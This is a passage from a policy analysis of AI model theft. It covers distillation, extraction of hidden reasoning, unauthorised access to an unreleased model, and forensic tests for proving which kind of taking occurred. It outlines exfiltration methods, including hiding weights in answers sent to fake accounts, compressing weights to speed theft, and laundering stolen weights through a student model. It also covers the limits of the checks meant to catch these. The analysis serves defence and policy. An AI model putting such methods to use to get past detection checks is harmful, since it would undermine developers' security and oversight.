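A customer can also get something close to hidden reasoning without exploiting any flaw. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning traces from only the questions, answers and summaries that a customer can see. In one test described by Panfilov and colleagues, a student model trained on reconstructed reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% for one trained only on the answers. A laboratory whose model seemed to have learned from OpenAI's hidden reasoning could therefore claim that it had reconstructed the reasoning from answers it had bought.

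This case may become rarer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes several layers of defence. O'Shei says that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Using an unreleased model without copying it

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a few members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the model for testing by a limited number of companies. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used this person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*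 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had stolen from the AI training company Mercor about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

No one has reported that the group copied the weights, learned how Anthropic had trained the model, or trained another model on its answers. Only the red line against unauthorised access covers what they did. A contractor's employee can hardly give friends permission to use a client's unreleased model, so it would be a weak defence to say that a working login had let them in.

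Nobody would want a government to confront another state over a few curious forum members, but it would be different if the users had worked for a foreign intelligence service. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. A foreign service could spend a few weeks using the model to look for vulnerabilities and keep what it found after Anthropic shut it out. Lohn argued that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what the model could do, but a contractor's login might have been enough.

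Anthropic can end an intruder's unauthorised use of its model, but it can't recall stolen weights. That is a good reason to treat unauthorised use as generally less serious than weight theft, though even a short period of use could do a lot of damage. A state that sets its red line at weight theft would have to rely on its existing threats against cyberattacks to deter whatever the intruder did next.

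### Stolen weights as a private teacher

An obvious way to hide the theft of a model's weights would be to use them only to train another model. The thief could run the stolen model on private machines, collect millions of answers, train a student model with a different architecture on them, and release only the student. Nobody has publicly documented such a case.

The student would also learn from much better material than an API provides, because the thief would have the teacher's full reasoning and, as in the original form of distillation, its probability for every possible token. No developer would be watching the traffic or closing accounts.

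The victim would call this weight theft. The thief could deny ever having the weights, and the student wouldn't contain a copy of them. If the student's resemblance to the victim's model was too close to explain away, the thief could admit to distillation, the lesser offence, and say it had bought the answers through an intermediary. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) recommend a hidden mark in the weights that helps a developer recognise a stolen copy, but such a mark presumably wouldn't carry over to a student with its own weights.

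A weights-only line technically applies because the theft took place before the student existed, but other governments might see only a suspiciously good student. If they responded as they would to distillation, the thief would face only a mild penalty for stealing a whole model. If they took the resemblance as proof of weight theft, they would sometimes retaliate against a state when a company had only distilled a model through an API.

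A red line against distillation might not help, because the House bill's definition hardly describes someone who queries a private copy, though the broader CNAS definition seems to fit. A red line against unauthorised access would cover an outsider who broke in to take the file, but perhaps not an employee who was allowed to open it.

Weight theft in progress can also look like distillation. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who has broken into the servers that run a model and hides the weights in ordinary-looking answers sent to fake accounts. A developer that noticed the accounts might well assume they belonged to a distiller, close them, and never search its servers for an intruder.

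A thief could also end up with an altered copy of the weights. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress the weights much more than usual by accepting some damage and repairing it with further training. They compressed a small open model about sixteenfold, retrained it on roughly one seven-thousandth as much text as its developer had used, and lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. They estimate that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. Many of the repaired model's weights would differ from the original's, so a red line on weight theft should cover compressed and altered copies as well as identical ones.

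### Second-hand and permitted distillation

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published its weights in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that doesn't forbid training other models on the model's answers. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without an account. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique elsewhere in the advisory, and they don't explain what was malicious about using this model.

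Unless the agencies left something out, Moonshot's use of GPT-oss-20b falls outside all four lines. The House bill excludes the model because its weights are public. Listing it beside Claude and GPT-5 was probably a mistake, and gives Chinese officials an easy example when they argue that Washington objects to ordinary engineering.

Second-hand distillation is harder to classify. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. Thinking Machines used a later model, Kimi K2.5, to generate training data for Inkling. If the allegation is true and K2.5 inherited some of what K2 had learned, Thinking Machines was training on a diluted form of OpenAI's work. The company had no obvious way to find out what had gone into K2.5.

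Even experts can't be sure whether one model was trained on another's outputs. When Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short piece of Claude's hidden reasoning, K3 continued in Claude's style and sometimes gave nearly the same answer. This is consistent with training on Claude's reasoning, but one of the team, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that "there's no proof". The team also looked for similarities in Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, had used while dealing with a hacking incident.

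A red line on distillation should apply only to the first extraction. OpenAI or Anthropic could say that a second-hand distiller, which trains on an open model distilled from theirs, still benefits from stolen capabilities. The distiller could point to the open model's licence. The distiller has the better argument, because a red line that covered every later model with those capabilities would soon reach American companies and universities. The line also has to cover anyone who arranged the first extraction. Otherwise, a laboratory could have a friendly company distil Claude and publish the result, and then train on the published model.

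Public records of other people's conversations raise a similar problem. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions that developers had posted online and recovered 315,320 pieces of hidden reasoning from them. Other users had already paid to generate all of this reasoning. A distiller who collected it the same way would not have to send the frontier model any prompts, so the model's developer might notice nothing in its traffic. The sessions were public, but nobody had meant the hidden reasoning in them to be readable. A red line at unauthorised access could cover decoding the reasoning, but would hardly cover downloading the sessions.

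### Outputs that reveal a method

A rival can sometimes learn details of a model's training or design without stealing a document or recruiting an engineer. The width of GPT-3.5 Turbo is one such detail, and recovered reasoning may reveal others. Panfilov and colleagues found that hard-to-read, clipped reasoning seemed more common in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. A rival might guess from this that OpenAI had not trained its models to reason in readable prose. The guess could be wrong, but the rival could test it on a model of its own.

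DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader comes closer to taking a method. Anthropic reported that Claude served as a reward model, the program that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Good reward models are hard to build, and developers may keep theirs secret. With enough of Claude's scores, DeepSeek could train a grader that applied similar standards. Anthropic could argue that DeepSeek had copied part of its training process, and DeepSeek could reply that it had bought opinions about its own model's work.

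Neither example crosses a red line on methods if that line covers only the bulk copying of code and documents. A broader line that also banned working out a method from a model's answers would be hard to defend, because US trade secret law generally lets people study a product they obtained honestly and figure out how it works. A distillation line would cover the grading if done on a large enough scale, but not the measurement of a model's width. Whether either example crossed a line on unauthorised access would depend entirely on the accounts used, and that line would treat a false account used to learn a training secret much like one used to collect recipes.

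### The cases against the four lines

| Case | Weights only | Weights and methods | Distillation | Unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer recovered through an API | Only if a fragment counts | Arguably, because it reveals the width | No | Not with an honest account |
| Hidden reasoning obtained through a flaw | No | Arguably | Yes, if used for training and volume isn't decisive | Probably |
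| Unreleased model used through a contractor's login | No | No | No, unless the answers train a student | Yes |
| Stolen weights used as a private teacher | Yes, but hard to see | Yes, but hard to see | Depends on the definition | Yes for an intruder, perhaps not for an insider |
| Training on an open model that was itself distilled | No | No | Only for whoever made or arranged the first extraction | No |
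| Training on an open-weight model as its licence allows | No | No | No | No |
| Methods worked out from a model's answers | No | Only under a very broad version | Only if the answers also train a model on a large scale | Not with an honest account |

The clearest boundary is between taking a complete set of weights and everything else. Queries have revealed a single layer of a model, but nobody has shown how to extract a whole frontier model that way, so a thief still has to get the file from the systems that hold it or from someone with access to them. It is much harder to tell from the evidence which side of the boundary a case falls on, because a thief who releases only a model distilled from the stolen weights can make the theft look like mere distillation.

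The boundary between distillation and stolen methods is the first to fail, because a hidden reasoning trace is both an output that can be used for distillation and a confidential record of how the model works. The developer and the distiller can both describe the trace accurately and still disagree about which line the distiller crossed. A government that wanted to punish extracting hidden reasoning would do better to make it a separate offence than to argue about which of the two it resembles.

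## How an accuser can prove which kind of taking occurred

A developer that accuses a rival of stealing its AI makes three claims: that somebody took something, that the rival was responsible, and that the thing taken was the weights, a training method or a large set of the model's answers. Evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for the others. Server logs may show that somebody copied a file without showing whom that person worked for. A close likeness between the two models may connect the rival to the developer without showing whether the rival had the weights or only the answers. A government that has set its red line at one kind of taking needs evidence for all three claims.

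### Catching the weights on their way out

The clearest evidence of weight theft is a record of a very large unauthorised transfer. An intruder who controls the servers that run a model may be able to avoid leaving such a record by hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

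A model computes a probability for every candidate for the next token of an answer, and the server uses a random number to choose one. The server generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the process and should get the same answer, apart from small rounding differences between runs. Under the proposal, a separate, well-isolated server repeats the calculation and estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token. An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some of the tokens, and the changed tokens tend to look unlikely. The check takes less computation than writing the answers did, because the second server can process a finished text all at once.

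In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check limited an intruder to less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity for hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief could also compress a frontier model as much as Brown, Rivera and colleagues compressed a small one, the 200 days would fall to less than two weeks. Rinberg and colleagues give the check's false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service with millions of customers.

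The check would also help a developer tell whether a group of fake accounts belongs to a distiller or is receiving hidden weights. A distiller wants the model's genuine answers, which would pass the check, while answers with weights hidden in them should fail it. But a software bug could also cause a failure, and a failure wouldn't identify the intruder. The check is no use against an employee who copies the file or a thief who takes a backup.

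### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a thief releases a model built from stolen weights, the victim can look for signs that it descends from the original. Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who start separately will end up with unrelated arrangements of weights. Training mostly changes what affects a model's answers. Many features of the weights, such as the order of the model's internal numbers, don't affect the answers, so they tend to survive even long retraining.

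Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, built a test on this. Each model has a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The test finds the rotation U that best maps one model's table onto the other's, finds the simple reordering P closest to that rotation, and then bounds the probability of so close a match between unrelated models:

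p ≤ n! · exp(−t² / 2)

Here n is the model's width and t measures how closely U agrees with P. The factor n! accounts for the test picking the best of all n! possible reorderings. Zhang and Goldstein took a small Qwen model with a width of 896, discarded its token table, and retrained it on 12 billion tokens with a different vocabulary. The agreement t was about 326, which gives a probability of around 10^−20,806. This rules out coincidence as a serious explanation, but the chance of a mistaken accusation is far higher, because a tester could mix up two files.

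They also compared five tests on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known ancestry:

| Test | What it compares | Accuracy | Derived models caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How training signals react to small changes in the input | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Directions of the weights | 99.2% | 94.3% |
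| PDF | Spread of the attention weights, layer by layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR (Zhang and Goldstein) | Alignment of the token tables | 100% | 100% |

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which appeared in July, is a more practical tool. It combines several of these signals and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's file. It found the right parent for all 13 derived models in its benchmark and made no false match in 107 difficult comparisons. That is a good result, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no false match in that many comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed theft, so the tool gives no verdict in doubtful cases.

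These tests need both models' weights. Chinese developers publish many of theirs, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so only the victim could run the comparison and everyone else would have to trust the result. If the suspect's weights are secret too, the accuser has to compare the models' behaviour through an API. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) addresses this situation. *Stemma* (2026) proposes sorting answers into a limited set of decisions, so that changes of wording matter less. But behaviour is easier to manipulate than weights. *SELF* (2025) warns that a dishonest accuser can craft prompts that make an independently trained model look like a copy of its own. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) says that most existing tests rely on rule-of-thumb thresholds with no statistical guarantee, which makes them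 a poor basis for sanctions.

A lineage test also can't detect distillation, which Bin Adil and Aamir call "invisible to weight forensics by construction". Zhang and Goldstein tested a similar case by training four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models matched when they shared a starting point, but not when they shared only a dataset. A student model trained on Claude's answers would therefore look unrelated to Claude, even if someone had stolen Claude's weights and used them to train the student privately. A negative result rules out a direct copy, but not either form of distillation.

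### The Pangu dispute

The best-known use of a lineage test concerned two Chinese companies, Huawei and Alibaba. On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of a model called Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had trained from scratch. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), arguing that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer of a model, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. (LeaFBench's PDF test uses the same method.) The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

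A second clue was in Huawei's published code, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reported. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said that it had referred to other open-source code under the relevant standards. That could explain the notice, since people often reuse code without reusing weights, but it doesn't explain the curves.

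The accuser was anonymous, and The Decoder noted that the analysis had been deleted from GitHub. A copy that sweetsky123 reposted in *LLM-Fingerprint* mentions messages from supposed Huawei insiders whose identities HonestAGI could not confirm. Bin Adil and Aamir later complained that no neutral party had been able to repeat the calculations, and that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models.

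The method's good score on LeaFBench makes the accusation more believable than it was in July 2025, and on balance the similarity suggests that Pangu inherited something from Qwen. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the test doesn't give a clear result for every pair of models. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

Even complete proof would have shown only that Huawei reused Alibaba's published weights and then misdescribed its own work. Proof that a Chinese model descended from the unpublished weights of Claude or GPT would be much more serious because it would mean those weights had leaked, though it wouldn't show who took them.

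### What account records can show about distillation

In a distillation case, the developer's own records are the best evidence that somebody collected answers in bulk. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. They also recommended comparing records across developers, cloud companies and resellers.

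The records don't show how the answers were used. A company could use them to train a model, to compare its own product with a competitor's, or to get work done. The agencies wrote, for instance, that MiniMax had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for internal software development. That may break Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation, and the two kinds of traffic could come from the same office. The agencies cited the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation was at the core of the Chinese companies' work. Scale is good evidence that a company was collecting answers deliberately, but weaker evidence of how much those answers contributed to a finished model.

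A distiller can also stay out of the records by buying conversations that other customers have had with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct querying.

### Marks and likenesses in the student

A developer can hide a watermark in the answers to connect them to a student model. One common kind uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at each step into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers would not notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. An unmarked model would choose green about half the time. If a suspect's model produced 560 green tokens in a sample of 1,000, that would be nearly four standard deviations above the expected 500, which would happen by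 chance less than once in 10,000 samples.

Yoon and colleagues list several weaknesses. A little further training may remove the preference, a distiller can have another model rephrase the answers before training on them, and somebody who learns the pattern can imitate it to frame an innocent company. If customers post thousands of marked answers online, a model trained on public web text could also pick up the preference, even if its developer never prompted the original model.

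A developer could deal with the last problem by giving each suspicious group of accounts a different mark. If a student model showed a mark used only in the answers to one group, that would be strong evidence of where its training data came from. The agencies already advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, though to spoil the training data rather than to create evidence. This is difficult to do without the distiller noticing. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that existing ways of spoiling reasoning traces often leave nonsensical words or repetition, which a distiller can filter out. They propose deleting a few influential sentences instead, so that the trace stays readable. A mark meant as evidence would have to be at least as hard to notice, and the developer would be deliberately altering the answers given to customers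 who might be innocent.

Without a mark, the accuser has only a likeness in style, such as favourite phrases, similar mistakes or a model that introduces itself as Claude. This is weak evidence because the web is full of text that Claude, GPT and Gemini wrote, and every developer that trains on recent web pages takes some of it in. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. The value of a likeness depends on how often it would appear anyway:

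odds after = odds before × P(likeness if distilled) / P(likeness if not distilled)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Claude-like style appears in 90% of models that distilled Claude and in 60% of models trained only on web text. Finding that style in a model multiplies the odds that it distilled Claude by 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should now be 60% confident that it did. A private mark that appeared in half of the distilled models and in one in a thousand of the others would multiply the odds by 500 and raise that person's confidence above 99%.

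In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was finding American "watermarks" deep inside Chinese models, which the Washington Examiner's *Washington's anti-China tech strategy is built on a dangerous illusion* took as a sign of a shift in strategy. He does not appear to have given any technical basis for the claim. He may have meant a statistical preference learned from watermarked answers, which would suggest distillation. He may instead have meant a mark hidden in the weights themselves, which would suggest that somebody had copied the file. If he was using the word loosely for a Claude-like style, the finding might show only that Chinese developers train on the web. These three meanings would support very different responses, and nobody outside the government can tell which is right.

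### Why stolen methods are the hardest to prove

A stolen method leaves neither related weights nor a record of queries. A similar method is almost as probable without theft as with it, so in the formula it hardly changes the odds of theft.

Independent discovery is nearly impossible to rule out because the evidence of what the rival's researchers had already worked out, and when, is in the rival's own notes, experiment logs and messages. The rival could publish these to clear itself, but that would give away its research, and sceptics could say it had altered the dates. Laboratories also start from the same published papers and run into the same problems, so it isn't surprising when they reach the same solution a few months apart.

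The best proof of copying is usually something copied by accident. Two teams may invent the same algorithm, but they are very unlikely to make the same spelling mistake in line 400 or to leave another company's copyright notice in their files. The copyright notice in Huawei's code showed that some of the code came from Alibaba more convincingly than any similarity of design could have. This kind of proof works for large thefts of code or documents, but not for an idea that fits in a sentence, which is too short to include such details.

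Accusers therefore depend mostly on evidence from the victim's side, such as Linwei Ding's uploads from Google. This evidence can show who took the documents and exactly which ones. It is harder to show that the new employer asked for the documents or used them, and xAI's first complaint against OpenAI failed because it did not show either.

### The September advisory as a test case

The agencies' advisory is the fullest public attempt to connect particular Chinese models with particular American ones, and its account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies wrote that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. It later released updates to both under similar names:

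| American model on the list | Release | DeepSeek's next V3 or R1 release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
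| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, the same day |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. OpenAI has no products with the names the agencies used.

On that reading, nine of the twelve models came out after the original R1 and can't have contributed to it. The updates explain some of the nine. Zhang and Goldstein's test confirmed that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 from an earlier model, so "V3" could reasonably mean the whole series. DeepSeek could also have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for the R1 update in May. But Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after what most people would call mid-2025. Sonnet 4.5 could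 have contributed to V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025, but not to any version of R1.

At least part of the agencies' sentence is therefore wrong. The simplest explanation is that somebody combined evidence from a longer campaign with a date range that covered only its beginning. Elsewhere in the advisory, the agencies say the campaign had been running since at least late 2024 and give no end date. Every model on the list would fit a campaign that ran to the end of 2025. The agencies do not appear to have corrected the advisory, and DeepSeek does not appear to have challenged it on this point.

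The error weakens the advisory as evidence about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before R1, and Anthropic had made its own accusation months earlier. The advisory's list omits OpenAI's o1, which R1 most resembled, and the few models on it that came early enough were not reasoning models. The advisory therefore doesn't establish whether American reasoning traces went into R1. The agencies may well know, but they haven't published the records that would let anyone else determine the dates.

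### What an accuser knows and what it can show

Governments have good reasons to keep such records secret. Publishing the signs that exposed a distiller would show distillers what to avoid next time, and releasing an intercepted message may reveal how an intelligence service obtained it. Companies have to protect their customers' data and may not want to disclose how an intruder got in.

The public often gets a conclusion without the evidence. The White House memorandum of April 2026, as quoted by PC Gamer, said the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale distillation, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", but neither statement gave readers anything to check. Claims also get stronger as people repeat them. The memorandum accused entities "principally based in China", but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*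 (2026) opened by accusing "China-backed actors", which implies that the state was involved. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

Accusers can sometimes publish evidence that outsiders can test. American officials had alleged, without offering technical support, that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue (November 2026), examined the companies' published weights and found traces of the random numbers from which training had begun. The patterns matched Blackwell hardware. DePue calls this support for the allegation, not proof, because it shows which chips created the starting values but not which ones did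 the training. The same kind of trace might help to clear a suspect, since a model that still carries its own random starting values probably didn't begin as a copy of somebody else's.

Gekker and colleagues want the United States to decide in advance how it will act when the accused state disputes responsibility. It would also need to decide how to act when the accused disputes the kind of taking. If a laboratory uses stolen weights only as a private teacher model, the government might learn of the theft from an intercepted message. But if the government keeps the message secret to protect its source, the laboratory can still admit only to distillation, and allies who see only the public evidence would probably think a response designed for weight theft far too harsh.

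## How much each kind of taking is worth to a rival

Whether a punishment is too harsh depends partly on how much the rival gained. The most useful common measure is how much sooner the rival reaches a given level of capability than it would have by itself. Some kinds of taking mainly save computing power, but that also saves time, because a developer that keeps adding chips would otherwise have had to wait until it had enough.

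### How far behind Chinese developers are

A rival gains little by copying a competitor that is barely ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that from January 2026, open-weight models, the best of which now come mostly from China, trailed the best closed models by about four months, or eight index points. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports the same lag from a Mozilla study.

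The gap seemed to be closing in the summer. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June, compared with 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A percentage gap in test scores doesn't convert neatly into months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch's index and Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 158. By late November, after new American restrictions on chips and distillation, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

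The estimates in months describe how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A thief cares more about how long it would take to match today's best model without stealing it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and considers it more uncertain because it depends on forecasts about chips and talent. If a Chinese developer improved at half the speed of the American leaders, it would need 14 months to make the progress they made in seven.

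### What stolen weights are worth

A developer that stole the best public American model would match it almost immediately, saving roughly four to nine months on current estimates, or longer if it was improving more slowly than the Americans. Stolen weights go out of date, so a developer relying on theft alone would have to steal again every few months to keep pace.

A rival would also need chips to run the stolen model. The United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. China's share is plenty for running a stolen model on important work, such as looking for software vulnerabilities, but a Chinese company would struggle to serve the model to as many customers as OpenAI does.

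Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the developer could serve it more cheaply. The thief might sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but Banerjee is sceptical of that price too, since a buyer could download a free model only a few months behind. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model, so the thief doesn't learn how to make the next one.

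Stealing an unreleased model could be worth far more. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster. A rival that used it for six months could in principle do two and a half years of research, though it would probably do less because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. The gain could still easily exceed the current gap between the two countries, and the rival would keep the results after the stolen model was out of date.

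A red line that treats all frontier weights alike would therefore cover thefts of very different seriousness. Stealing the weights of a model available through a public API might save a rival half a year, while stealing those of a model its developer keeps for its own research, which a rival can't distil, might save several times as long.

### What a stolen method is worth

A better training method lets a developer do more with the chips it has. If a method triples efficiency, a training run of 10^26 operations gives the result that would otherwise have taken 3 × 10^26. The time saved is how long the rival's supply of computing power would have taken to triple:

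years saved = ln(m) / ln(g)

A stolen method that makes training m times more efficient saves a rival ln m / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the rival's computing power grows each year. With m = 3 and g = 2.5, that is about 1.2 years. If export controls on chips slowed the rival's growth to 1.5-fold a year, the same method would save 2.7 years. A stolen method is therefore worth more to a rival when chip controls are more effective.

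A threefold gain in efficiency is a lot for one method, though. In 2025 Moonshot reported that its version of a training algorithm called Muon needed about half as much computation as the standard one. By the formula, that saves about nine months. Efficiency across the whole field has improved about 2.8-fold a year over the long run, so a thief who wanted a threefold gain would usually have to take about a year's worth of everyone's discoveries, which is more like a complete training pipeline than a single method.

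Reasoning models may be an exception. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the move to reasoning as a much larger boost to efficiency than most innovations. It was also hard to keep secret. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. An older example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to its performance within seven months.

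A stolen secret has its full value only if the rival wouldn't have discovered it independently for a long time. Suppose a rival steals a method that triples efficiency but would have found it four months later anyway. The rival has to train a new model either way, which takes perhaps three months, so the theft brings that model forward by four months rather than 1.2 years.

A stolen method can't make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI. If a leader with ten times the chips also has a method that triples efficiency, its effective advantage is thirtyfold. If a rival steals the method, the leader's advantage falls to tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations helps developers with fewer chips much more than it helps the leaders, who can copy from their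 rivals too.

A developer's record of what didn't work may be the most valuable thing to steal. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying published or rumoured methods evidently doesn't spare them the testing. A developer's experiment logs might let a rival skip many of those tests, but nobody seems to have estimated how much this would save.

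### What experiments show about distillation

Researchers can measure the effect of distillation on small models because they control what goes into the training. In the best-known example, DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, roughly 4 billion tokens. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% after this training, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

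Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training the students would have needed to do as well without R1's help. On MATH, a set of competition problems, distillation reduced the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reduction was only severalfold. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning, which an outside distiller would normally lack.

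Three experiments from 2026 are closer to what an outsider could do:

- *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on reasoning traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, the researchers also trained it on questions and answers alone.
- *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to teach Qwen3-4B. The students saw only the teacher's text, and the training scored the student's own attempts instead of having it copy.
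- *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let students with 4 billion and 9 billion weights ask a stronger model for advice during long tasks, then tested them without the adviser.

| Experiment | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Distillation Game* | Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.8% | 52–55% |
| *The Distillation Game* | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 1.0% | 12–16% |
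| *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* | AIME 2024 | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* | GPQA | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, 9-billion-weight student | Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | – | 9.9 points higher |
| *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, 9-billion-weight student | Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | – | 4.4 points higher |

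The gains are very uneven. Training on GPT-5.2's outputs improved Qwen a great deal in mathematics and very little in science. Training the Llama student on questions and answers alone produced most of its improvement on MATH, raising its score to 11%, but raised its GSM8K score only to 3%. The untrained Llama student scored below 1% on GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics, perhaps partly because it wasn't giving its answers in the expected form. If so, the jump to 55% exaggerates how much it learned. The Qwen student started with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so some of its improvement may be ability it already had.

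The experiment with the adviser comes closest to separating the teacher's contribution from the effect of extra training. Students scored 59.8 on the researchers' main test with the full method, 55.4 when they simply imitated the adviser, and 52.1 when they learned only from their own unaided successes. The adviser therefore added up to about eight points, a useful but modest gain, and students that only imitated it got less than half of that.

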